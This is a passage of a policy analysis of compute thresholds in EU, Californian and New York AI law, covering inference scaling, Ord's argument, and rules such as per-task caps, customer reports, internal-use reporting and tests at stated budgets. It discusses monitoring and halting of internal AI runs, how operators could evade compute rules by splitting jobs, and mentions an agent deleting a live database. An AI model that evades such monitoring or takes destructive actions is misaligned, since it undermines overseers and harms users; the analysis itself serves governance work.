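In the EU, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also change the threshold. As of April, experts and EU governments had urged it to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). In September, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) still listed 10²⁵ as the figure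 in force.

The two American laws add a test of company size. In California, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's AI policy database, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses nearly identical definitions. New York's law does not cover a company that only uses or hosts someone else's model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Such a company could therefore run the model with any amount of inference compute without becoming a frontier developer, the law's term for a company that trains models above the threshold.

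### What counts towards the total

None of the three laws counts the compute that customers use after a model's release. The EU Act does count some inference before release. Its recital 111 includes all computation intended to improve a model before deployment, such as synthetic data generation, where a model is run to write training material. Ansari's statement that the EU threshold doesn't address inference is therefore right about deployment but too broad about training.

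Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that trains on generated data that isn't public must count the compute used to generate all of that data, including any it discarded. Suppose a developer uses a model with 100 billion active parameters to generate ten trillion tokens, and keeps the best trillion. By the rule of thumb for inference, generating the tokens takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. Training a new model of the same size on the trillion tokens it kept takes only 6 × 10²³, so most of the compute the developer must count for this step is inference.

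The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly available data, run safety evaluations, or train a parent model whose outputs are used to train a new one. This last exclusion matters when developers improve models in rounds. Suppose each of ten rounds uses 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If every round continues training the same model, the total is 3 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. But if every round trains a new model on the previous model's outputs, then under a literal reading of the guidelines, the last model's total is only 3 × 10²⁴.

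California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model has to produce answers during reinforcement learning, so including that inference is natural. But neither law mentions synthetic data. If a developer spends 7 × 10²⁵ operations on training and 4 × 10²⁵ on generating private data, the EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. The Californian total could be the same or only 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold, depending on whether generating data is part of the "training run".

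Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may be another gap. The National Law Review described a version of the RAISE Act that explicitly included distilled models, but the amended definition has no such clause.

### A filter, not a measurement

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend training-compute thresholds as an initial filter that selects models for closer examination. On this view, the evaluations that follow determine how dangerous a model is. Supporters of the thresholds don't claim that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations is twice as dangerous as one trained with 10²⁵.

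Missing a dangerous model is a more serious mistake for a filter than catching a harmless one, because a dangerous model below the threshold may get no official examination at all, while a harmless model above it means some testing and paperwork for its developer. Showing that many large models are harmless therefore does little to weaken the case for the threshold, although the burden grows as more models cross it. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2024 and none known to be above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast in April 2025 that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶.

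Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker expected fixed thresholds to fail because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute, and because techniques applied after training can improve a model without adding to its training compute total.

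California politicians also had some doubts about using training compute to measure risk. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked in his veto message whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later, California enacted SB 53 with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models behind the frontier may eventually pose catastrophic risks too and require further legislation.

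Later critics made the objection more specific. Pistillo and Villalobos listed four ways to gain capability while staying below a threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, using one model to teach another, enlarging a trained model, and spending more on inference. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that the EU threshold might miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators interpreted its wording on training compute quite broadly. The Commission's guidelines, published five months later, interpreted it broadly enough to cover the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but not deployment compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that even people who favour thresholds disagree about whether to count deployment compute.

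### Ord's argument from inference at deployment

Ord, whose work on agents' failure rates came up earlier, gives the fullest version of the objection from inference. The argument about models in use comes down to this:

1. Training-compute thresholds are useful because they pick out the models most likely to have dangerous capabilities.
2. Extra compute at run time can improve a model's performance as much as extra training would.
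3. The thresholds leave out compute at run time.
4. So a model trained below a threshold can match one trained above it, and the threshold will miss it.

Under the legal texts, the thresholds exclude compute used to run a deployed model, so the argument depends mainly on how much training that compute can replace. Ord uses the rate mentioned earlier, at which ten times as much inference compute is equivalent to three to ten times as much compute in pre-training, the main phase of training. This rate comes from a 2023 estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much inference compute.

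The example is within the estimated range but assumes that extra inference substitutes fairly well for training. Increasing inference compute by a factor of 10,000 takes four tenfold steps. If each step improves performance as much as tripling the training compute would, the model performs as if its developer had used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, which is above the EU threshold but just below the American one. If each step is equivalent to ten times the training compute, the figure is 10²⁸. Both calculations assume that performance keeps improving through all four steps, but Ord says that gains often level off after a few.

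That limit can rise, however. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Ord also points out that someone doesn't need to scale up compute for every task. They could use 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important ones, which would be far too expensive for a public service but might suit an attacker with a single target.

Ord doesn't think regulators must abandon the thresholds. Models with a great deal of training can use extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above them. One fix would be to add a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to use long reasoning, but Ord notes that this would make the rule less clear, and clarity is its main attraction.

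### Inference inside training

Ord treats inference during development as a separate case. A developer can use iterated distillation and amplification, which means letting a model think for a long time, training a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeating the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is the best example of a model improving by training on the results of its own search. At each stage, the program used thousands of calls to its neural network to search through possible moves, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search found. After 40 days, the program reached a rating of about 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The final network was still rated 3,055 without any search, which is professional strength, so training had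 put much of the benefit of search into the network itself.

The threshold problem is different here because the EU count includes inference during training, which Ord expects to push a model above the threshold. But the relevant duties apply only when a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could develop a much stronger model and use it internally without outsiders knowing. California's reports on internal use partly address this problem for large developers.

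It is also uncertain whether the process works for language models. A game of Go has a clear winner, but the quality of most written work is harder to check. Ord says the process may level off quickly, and that by October 2025 no lab had visibly succeeded with it.

If it does work, it weakens the case for monitoring an agent's inference compute. The developer uses the compute once, and the finished model can then give strong answers with few tokens, so monitoring the deployed agent would show little compute use.

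### The reply from MIRI's fellowship

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's argument against public benchmark results. The essay comes from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The agreement would require approval and oversight for training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. It would also prohibit post-training (refinement after pre-training) above 10²³ operations.

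These thresholds are very low. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares several proposed treaties, two of which would start regulating at 10²⁵ and prohibit training only above 10²⁷. All eight small models in the Commission's guidelines, which have between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, used more than 10²². If inference let developers get around MIRI's proposal, there would be little room to lower the thresholds further.

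Ruiloba Portilla finds that inference scaling makes training-compute thresholds less reliable but still useful. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of inference tokens, and in every period examined, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300.

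The essay describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders. Either number fits the older estimate that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. The increase in operations may be smaller than the increase in tokens. If the model with less training also has a third as many active parameters, 14 times the tokens takes only about five times the operations.

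The evidence that scores level off is weaker. Most of it compares different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens, so a flat curve could mean that extra tokens stop helping, or that the models that write the most aren't the best. The benchmarks also consist mainly of questions with definite answers. On AISI's break-in tasks, by contrast, models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The essay leaves out repeated attempts, which can be an effective way for an attacker to use compute.

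A comparison of two open models that OpenAI released together is more informative because it varies the reasoning effort within each model. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, had about nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score also rose about five times as much with each increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more from extra tokens on tau2-bench, but the larger one generally gained more on harder benchmarks. This suggests that a small model has trouble catching up on hard tasks because extra tokens raise its score less, whereas Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training best on such tasks. The result is reassuring for thresholds meant to catch dangerous models, although it comes from one pair of models.

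The essay is less reassuring about inference used during training. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of about 73 per year, and developers increasingly train small models on large amounts of data. Both trends make synthetic data cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla can't tell from public data whether any lab is using synthetic data in the loop Ord describes.

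### How far a tenfold gain moves a threshold

The essay also reports that reasoning models achieved a tenfold compute-equivalent gain on GPQA and two mathematics tests, meaning that a model of similar scale without reasoning would need ten times the training compute to score as well. Ruiloba Portilla doesn't apply this figure to MIRI's thresholds, though doing so is simple.

On those tests, a reasoning model trained with just under 10²⁴ operations would perform like a non-reasoning model trained with just under 10²⁵. A reasoning model trained with just under 10²², which would need no approval, would perform like a non-reasoning model trained with about 10²³. If MIRI chose its thresholds with non-reasoning models in mind, that second model would still be a factor of ten in training compute below the performance level that the prohibition at 10²⁴ was meant to represent. The proposal would then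 need thresholds of 10²¹ and 10²³ to hold the same levels of performance. If MIRI already allowed for reasoning, the thresholds wouldn't need to change.

The same adjustment would lower the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ and the American ones from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI figures that Ord cites, the compute used to pre-train language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, a tenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth. That is a substantial shift, but a regulator who reviews the threshold every year or two could keep up. The regulator would also have more models to examine. In the forecast for 2028, about twice as many models exceed 10²⁵ as exceed 10²⁶.

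Part of the tenfold gain also comes from training. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, and the laws count that compute but not the compute used at inference. The gain largely happened once, when reasoning models replaced models that answered directly. The important question now is how much more users can gain by giving a reasoning model a larger inference budget.

Estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute vary widely. The table shows how much training compute a model using the extra inference would need to match a model trained at each legal threshold.

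| Estimate | Extra inference | Training saved | Needed to match 10²⁵ | Needed to match 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiloba Portilla, science questions | 14–25× | 10× | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, usual case | 100–1,000× | about 100× | about 10²³ | about 10²⁴ |
| Ord's example | 10,000× | 1,000× | 10²² | 10²³ |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000–1,000,000× | 1,000–10,000× | 10²¹–10²² | 10²²–10²³ |

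The larger savings are much less certain. Ord's example uses Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate, and Villalobos also co-wrote the paper with Pistillo, so the rows aren't independent. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the underlying experiments weren't designed to measure such savings. The larger savings also imply implausibly small models. A model trained with 10²² operations would have less training than any of the Commission's eight small examples, and it is hard to believe that it could match a model trained with 10²⁵ on a long break-in, however many tokens it used. A shift of one order of magnitude is reasonably well supported, two are possible on suitable tasks, and three or more are speculative.

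### Why the argument doesn't make inference compute a risk signal

Ord's argument shows that training compute has become a less reliable sign of capability. It doesn't follow that inference compute is a good sign of it. Take the rate in Ord's example, where four tenfold increases in inference are worth three in training, and apply it to three invented models:

| Model | Training compute | Inference, relative to normal | Performs like a model trained with |
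|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁶ | 1× | 10²⁶ |
| B | 10²⁴ | 100× | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 10²³ | 1,000× | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |

Training compute still ranks the three models correctly, though it exaggerates the differences between them. Inference compute ranks them in reverse order, because the models with the least training use the most inference to make up for it. A regulator who looked only at inference would examine model C first and model A last.

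In this example, inference compute is informative when the regulator also knows the model's training compute. A regulator who knows that B has a training total of 10²⁴ can conclude from its hundredfold inference budget that it may perform like a much larger model, which agrees with the experiments on budgets. Ord's argument is only about capability, so it gives no reason to expect that a model that uses more inference will break rules more often or do more harm when it breaks them.

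Inference compute also lacks the practical advantages of training compute. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does fairly well on all three criteria. A developer can't know before release how much inference its customers will buy, and the same model may answer a trivial question for one customer and run for days for another.

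Regulators can account for inference compute without counting it towards the threshold, by testing models with large inference budgets. Ord reports that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to take inference compute into account. But the code's requirements for the most advanced models apply only to those the EU has already classified as posing systemic risk. To cover a dangerous model below the 10²⁵ threshold, the Commission would have to use its power to designate models based on their capabilities, and someone would have to test the model first.

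## What a rule based on inference compute would have to measure

A legislator who wanted to regulate inference compute could count it per task, per customer or per developer. The legislator could instead leave use unregulated and specify how much compute a developer must give a model when testing it.

| Rule | What it measures | Who can observe it | Role of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger or cap on each task | Compute used on one job | Mainly whoever runs the agent | Evidence of danger |
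| Reports on the largest customers | Total use per account | Cloud companies and model providers | Measure of scale |
| Reports on internal use | A developer's total use of its own models | The developer | Measure of scale |
| Tests at stated budgets | What a model can do with a given amount | Whoever runs the test | Condition of the test |

### A trigger or cap on each task

A per-task rule would stop an agent, or require a person to review its work, once the agent had used a set amount of compute. The training thresholds don't help in choosing that amount, because single tasks use far less compute. The next table estimates how many operations four jobs would take on a model with 200 billion active parameters. The estimates assume that every token is freshly processed, so they are too high for agents that use a cache.

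| Job | Tokens | Operations | How far below the EU's 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a live database | 5,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 5 billion times |
| A job of a million tokens | 1 million | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 25 million times |
| One break-in attempt at AISI's limit | 50 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 500,000 times |
| Carlini's compiler | 2 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ | 12,500 times |

A threshold low enough to flag the deletion would flag nearly everything else, since a coding agent's first prompt can be 5,000 tokens long. A threshold of a million tokens would miss the deletion and still flag ordinary repairs. Two of the models in Dan and colleagues' tests used between 1.3 and 3.7 million tokens per solved repair task. A threshold of 30 million tokens would not flag most repairs, but it would flag long attacks only until newer models could complete them with fewer tokens than that.

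The rule also needs a definition of a task. Carlini's agents read their 2 billion tokens over nearly 2,000 sessions, or about a million per session. With a threshold of 10 million tokens, the average session would fall well below it if each session counted as a task, but the compiler would be at 200 times the threshold if it counted as a single task. Only the person running the agents can be sure that the sessions belong together. The model's provider sees a stream of calls, and Anthropic couldn't link its API customers' calls into runs even for its own research. Enforcement would therefore depend on operators' own descriptions of their work, and an operator who wanted to hide a large job could describe it as many small ones.

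Converting tokens into operations is easier. Developers can fill in the EU's *Model Documentation Form* to meet the transparency part of its code of practice. The form has a field for the number of operations a model needs for a benchmark job, such as generating 100,000 tokens. The model in the table would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations for that example. The EU's AI Office can request this figure, but it describes the model rather than anyone's use of it.

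*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the part of the EU's code that covers the most advanced models, lists an agent's access to computing power as one possible source of systemic risk, along with its tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users and how easily the model can run in parallel. A developer has to consider these together. This is easier to defend than a trigger based on compute alone, because a large compute budget matters more for an agent that can reach a power grid than for one confined to a test folder.

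A cap can also reduce danger directly, while a trigger for review reduces it only if someone acts on it. In AISI's tests, the best models could complete only much shorter hacking tasks when they had a smaller token budget. A company can reasonably impose such a cap on its own agents, but a general law would ban long legitimate jobs along with long attacks.

### Reports on the largest customers

Know-your-customer duties come from banking, where banks must verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a version for cloud companies, which would have to verify the identities of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The reporting duty concerned training runs, which are far easier to notice than attacks.

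A cloud company would see far more chip use from a large training run than from an AI agent's break-in attempt. On the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips, a training run at the EU threshold takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, while a 50-million-token break-in attempt, at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, takes about 11. Real inference often uses chips less efficiently than that, but even at a tenth of the speed the attempt would take only about 110 chip-hours, less than many small businesses rent in a week.

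A reporting threshold based on tokens has the same problem. Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts in a month, each using 50 million tokens. That is 50 billion tokens, and it would cost $10,000 at AISI's average of about $10 per run. Meta's 85,000 workers used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million each, so the attacker would use about as many as 71 Meta workers. Meta ranked staff by token use, which inflated its total, and at other companies it might take several hundred people to match the attacker. A threshold low enough to cover the attacker would still cover many ordinary software companies.

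Providers can see different things depending on what they sell. A company that rents out chips knows who pays, which chips they use and for how long, and how much data moves in and out. It usually doesn't know which model is running or what the model writes, and would have to look inside the customer's systems to find out. A company that serves a model through an API handles the text, so it can check it for stolen passwords or attack code. A token count is among the least informative things such a company knows about a customer.

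Requiring providers to report only customers' names and compute totals protects privacy better than requiring them to inspect prompts, but totals alone don't show whether a customer is a fraud ring or a hospital. Lowering the threshold to include small attackers would also mean collecting identity documents from many more people who have done nothing suspicious. Investigators could use these identity records to trace an account after an attack, but a provider could keep them without any compute threshold.

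Reports on large customers would be more useful for detecting activities that require a lot of inference, such as generating synthetic training data. A customer who bought trillions of tokens of output might be training a new model that no regulator knew about. A popular translation service could use just as many tokens, so the report would be a reason to ask the customer what the tokens were for.

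### A developer's use of its own models

The case for counting total compute is stronger when the agents are used inside the companies that build the models. If agents do a growing share of a developer's research, outsiders have reason to want to know how much work the agents do overall, and they can't learn that from any single task.

California's SB 53 already covers internal use to some extent. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes a clause requiring large developers to describe how they review risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". A threshold for inference compute could make "extensively" precise. For example, the rule could apply once a developer's agents used more than a stated number of operations in a month.

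Developers can observe their own use of inference compute. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every inference workload in the company's research infrastructure, including the agents it runs for training and evaluation. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. A company that can find and stop every workload should be able to add up the compute those workloads use. It would also have to sort the total by purpose, because the same number of operations might go to research agents, synthetic data or safety tests.

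Total compute is an imperfect measure even of scale, because the amount of work agents can do with it changes. Suppose a developer uses 3 × 10²³ operations a month on research agents, again with 200 billion active parameters. The agents process 750 billion fresh tokens, enough for 375,000 tasks at 2 million each. If the next model needs a tenth as many tokens per task, the agents can complete 3.75 million tasks with the same compute, and a regulator who looked only at the total would see no change.

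A useful report would have to give the compute per completed task as well as the total, because the same total can cover very different numbers of tasks. Ord cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. But if better performance requires 100 times as much inference per task, Ord points out, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks.

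Total inference compute is no guide to which internal runs are dangerous. OpenAI chooses which runs to monitor based on the model's capability and its access to tools, not the number of tokens. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, which it thought might have critical cyber capabilities, it extended the requirement to all inference with tools.

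OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies a good deal between workloads. This suggests that regulators could use internal compute reports to check monitoring, even if compute itself isn't dangerous. Suppose a developer reports 10²⁴ operations of internal work with tools and 2 × 10²² on monitoring. That is 2%, a tenth of OpenAI's rate. The developer may have found a method that needs less compute, or it may be monitoring only a tenth of the work. A regulator couldn't tell which from the ratio alone, but could ask the developer what method it uses and how much of the work it monitors.

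### Tests at stated budgets

A test rule would require developers to report what a model can do with a given inference compute budget, and to use those results when they decide whether it has crossed a danger threshold. The rule would treat compute as a test condition, like the speed in a crash test, and need not assume that compute alone makes a model dangerous.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, made the best-known proposal of this kind in a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*. He argued that single benchmark scores obscure trends in both capability and safety. He proposed evaluating models at different levels of compute and updating companies' preparedness frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". These frameworks set out developers' danger thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches them.

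The token budget for an evaluation can decide its result. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Suppose its success rate rises by the same amount each time the tokens double, and a developer's policy treats 20% as dangerous. The model reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. An evaluator who stops at 10 million would measure 17.5% and clear the model, while one who stops at 20 million would measure about 23% and find it dangerous. Both would have followed the policy unless it specified a budget.

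The word "realistic" in Brown's proposal is hard to define. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* addresses this by requiring developers who sign it to use testing methods that at least match what the relevant misusers could do. The methods must also minimise the risk of underestimating a model, for example by adapting test-time compute, another name for inference compute. Testing teams must have "adequate compute budgets", enough for long runs, parallel runs and repeats.

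The code gives no figure for any of this, though it suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Its rules on protecting models from theft describe a serious non-state attacker as having several months, up to €1 million and the skills of about ten professionals. The code doesn't apply that sum to test budgets, but it would be a reasonable starting point. If such a group spent a tenth of the €1 million on inference, it could afford roughly 10,000 runs at AISI's average cost. A test that made five attempts per task would poorly represent that attacker, at least on tasks where repetition helps.

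Companies' own policies are similarly general. METR compared twelve of them in December 2025 and found commitments to draw out a model's full capabilities in seven. Several refer to resources:

| Company | What the policy requires of tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers |
| OpenAI | The highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds |
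| Microsoft | Results extrapolated to the resources of the actors in its threat models |
| Meta | May consider an attacker's costs and access to compute |

None of the clauses METR quotes gives a budget in tokens or money. OpenAI's comes closest to accounting for the effect of the tester's effort on the result, since it treats any single round of testing as a lower bound. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise its framework to reflect more capable models, but its announcement didn't mention test budgets.

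In some cases, developers' testing already goes further than the written policies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the EU code with what eight developers had reported about their tests. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and, in some weapons-related tests, results that count as a success if any of five attempts succeeds. A reader would still need the actual limits to know whether two companies' results are comparable.

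A stated budget would also be easier to check than most of what companies now promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Phrases such as "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell what a company had committed to. If a company promised to test with 100 million tokens and 20 attempts per task, an auditor could check the logs to see whether it had.

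But companies have a reason to avoid such promises. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that commits to a number takes on a legal risk that a company promising "adequate" tests largely avoids. This is a reason to put the number in the rule, where it would bind every large developer equally.

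Besides the number of tokens, a rule would have to specify the number of attempts, the reasoning effort, whether safeguards are off, and whether the scaffold can handle a long history, since a bad scaffold wastes a large budget. It would also need a way to tell when a budget is too small, which is the purpose of AISI's minimum informative budgets. Otherwise a developer could meet the requirement with a test that stopped while the agent's score was still rising with more compute.

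Cost is a weak objection to repeated runs on short tasks. Ten runs on each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $7,100 at $10 a run. Time is a bigger obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with four weeks could complete only about 15 such runs in sequence. Outside evaluators often have little time, so they would need to run many attempts in parallel, and their access to the model is often limited.

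A test with a large inference budget would catch dangerous capabilities that a test with a small one misses. It wouldn't measure how often an agent breaks rules in ordinary work, or how much damage it could do with the permissions a particular customer gives it. It would also miss any model that nobody is required to test, though developers can choose to do more than the law requires. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so it can apply to a model trained below them.

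### Splitting, falling costs and private hardware

People may be able to get around any rule that counts compute use by dividing their work. A per-task trigger fails as soon as an operator starts a second run. A trigger based on a customer's total use still works in that case, but it fails if the customer opens a second account, especially with another company. Defenders of these rules can reply that splitting the work hurts performance. McFadyen and colleagues found that, on step-by-step tasks, ten short runs did worse than one long one unless the total budget was close to the limit. The loss is smaller if each run leaves notes for the next. A rule based on tests handles splitting better, because evaluators can also divide the work and report how well that succeeds.

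Another objection is that any fixed threshold will soon be out of date. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 73-fold a year by Ruiloba Portilla's median estimate, or 27-fold by a different average that leaves out one distorted group of results. At the lower rate, a threshold of $1,000 per task would let through work a year from now that costs $27,000 today. A threshold set in computing operations instead of dollars should last longer, since some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, but it would still become outdated as models improved.

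Regulators could revise an inference threshold, as they can with training thresholds, but they would have to do so much more often, and each revision would bring more ordinary use under the rule. Falling costs are a reason to state test budgets in money. An attacker with $10,000 will be able to buy more work next year, and so will a tester with the same budget. A fixed token budget might not keep up with what attackers can buy. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the number of tokens at which models reach their best scores has generally risen over time.

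Developers' published results would still go out of date. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes required a comprehensive new assessment when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's capabilities had accumulated, or when automated tests showed a gain equivalent to at least quadrupling the effective compute. A rule could also require a new assessment after a large fall in the cost of inference.

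The hardest objection concerns open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. No provider sees that use, so neither a per-task trigger nor a customer report would cover it. Ord's partial reply is that if strong performance takes a great deal of inference, a free copy of a model is worth less, because its user still has to pay for the compute. This should restrain people who want to run an open model on a large scale, and their chip purchases may also be visible. But Ord adds that it doesn't help against people who need high performance on only a few tasks, and inference scaling could make more models good enough for them.

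Tests before release can still cover open models if the developer has a duty to test and chooses the compute budget with release in mind. OpenAI's policy already calls for tests that match the access people will have, including fine-tuning if the company plans to publish a model's weights, and the same reasoning applies to compute. A company that hosts its own model can lower a customer's compute limit if the original test proves too optimistic. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, so it should test with more compute than a typical attacker would use today.
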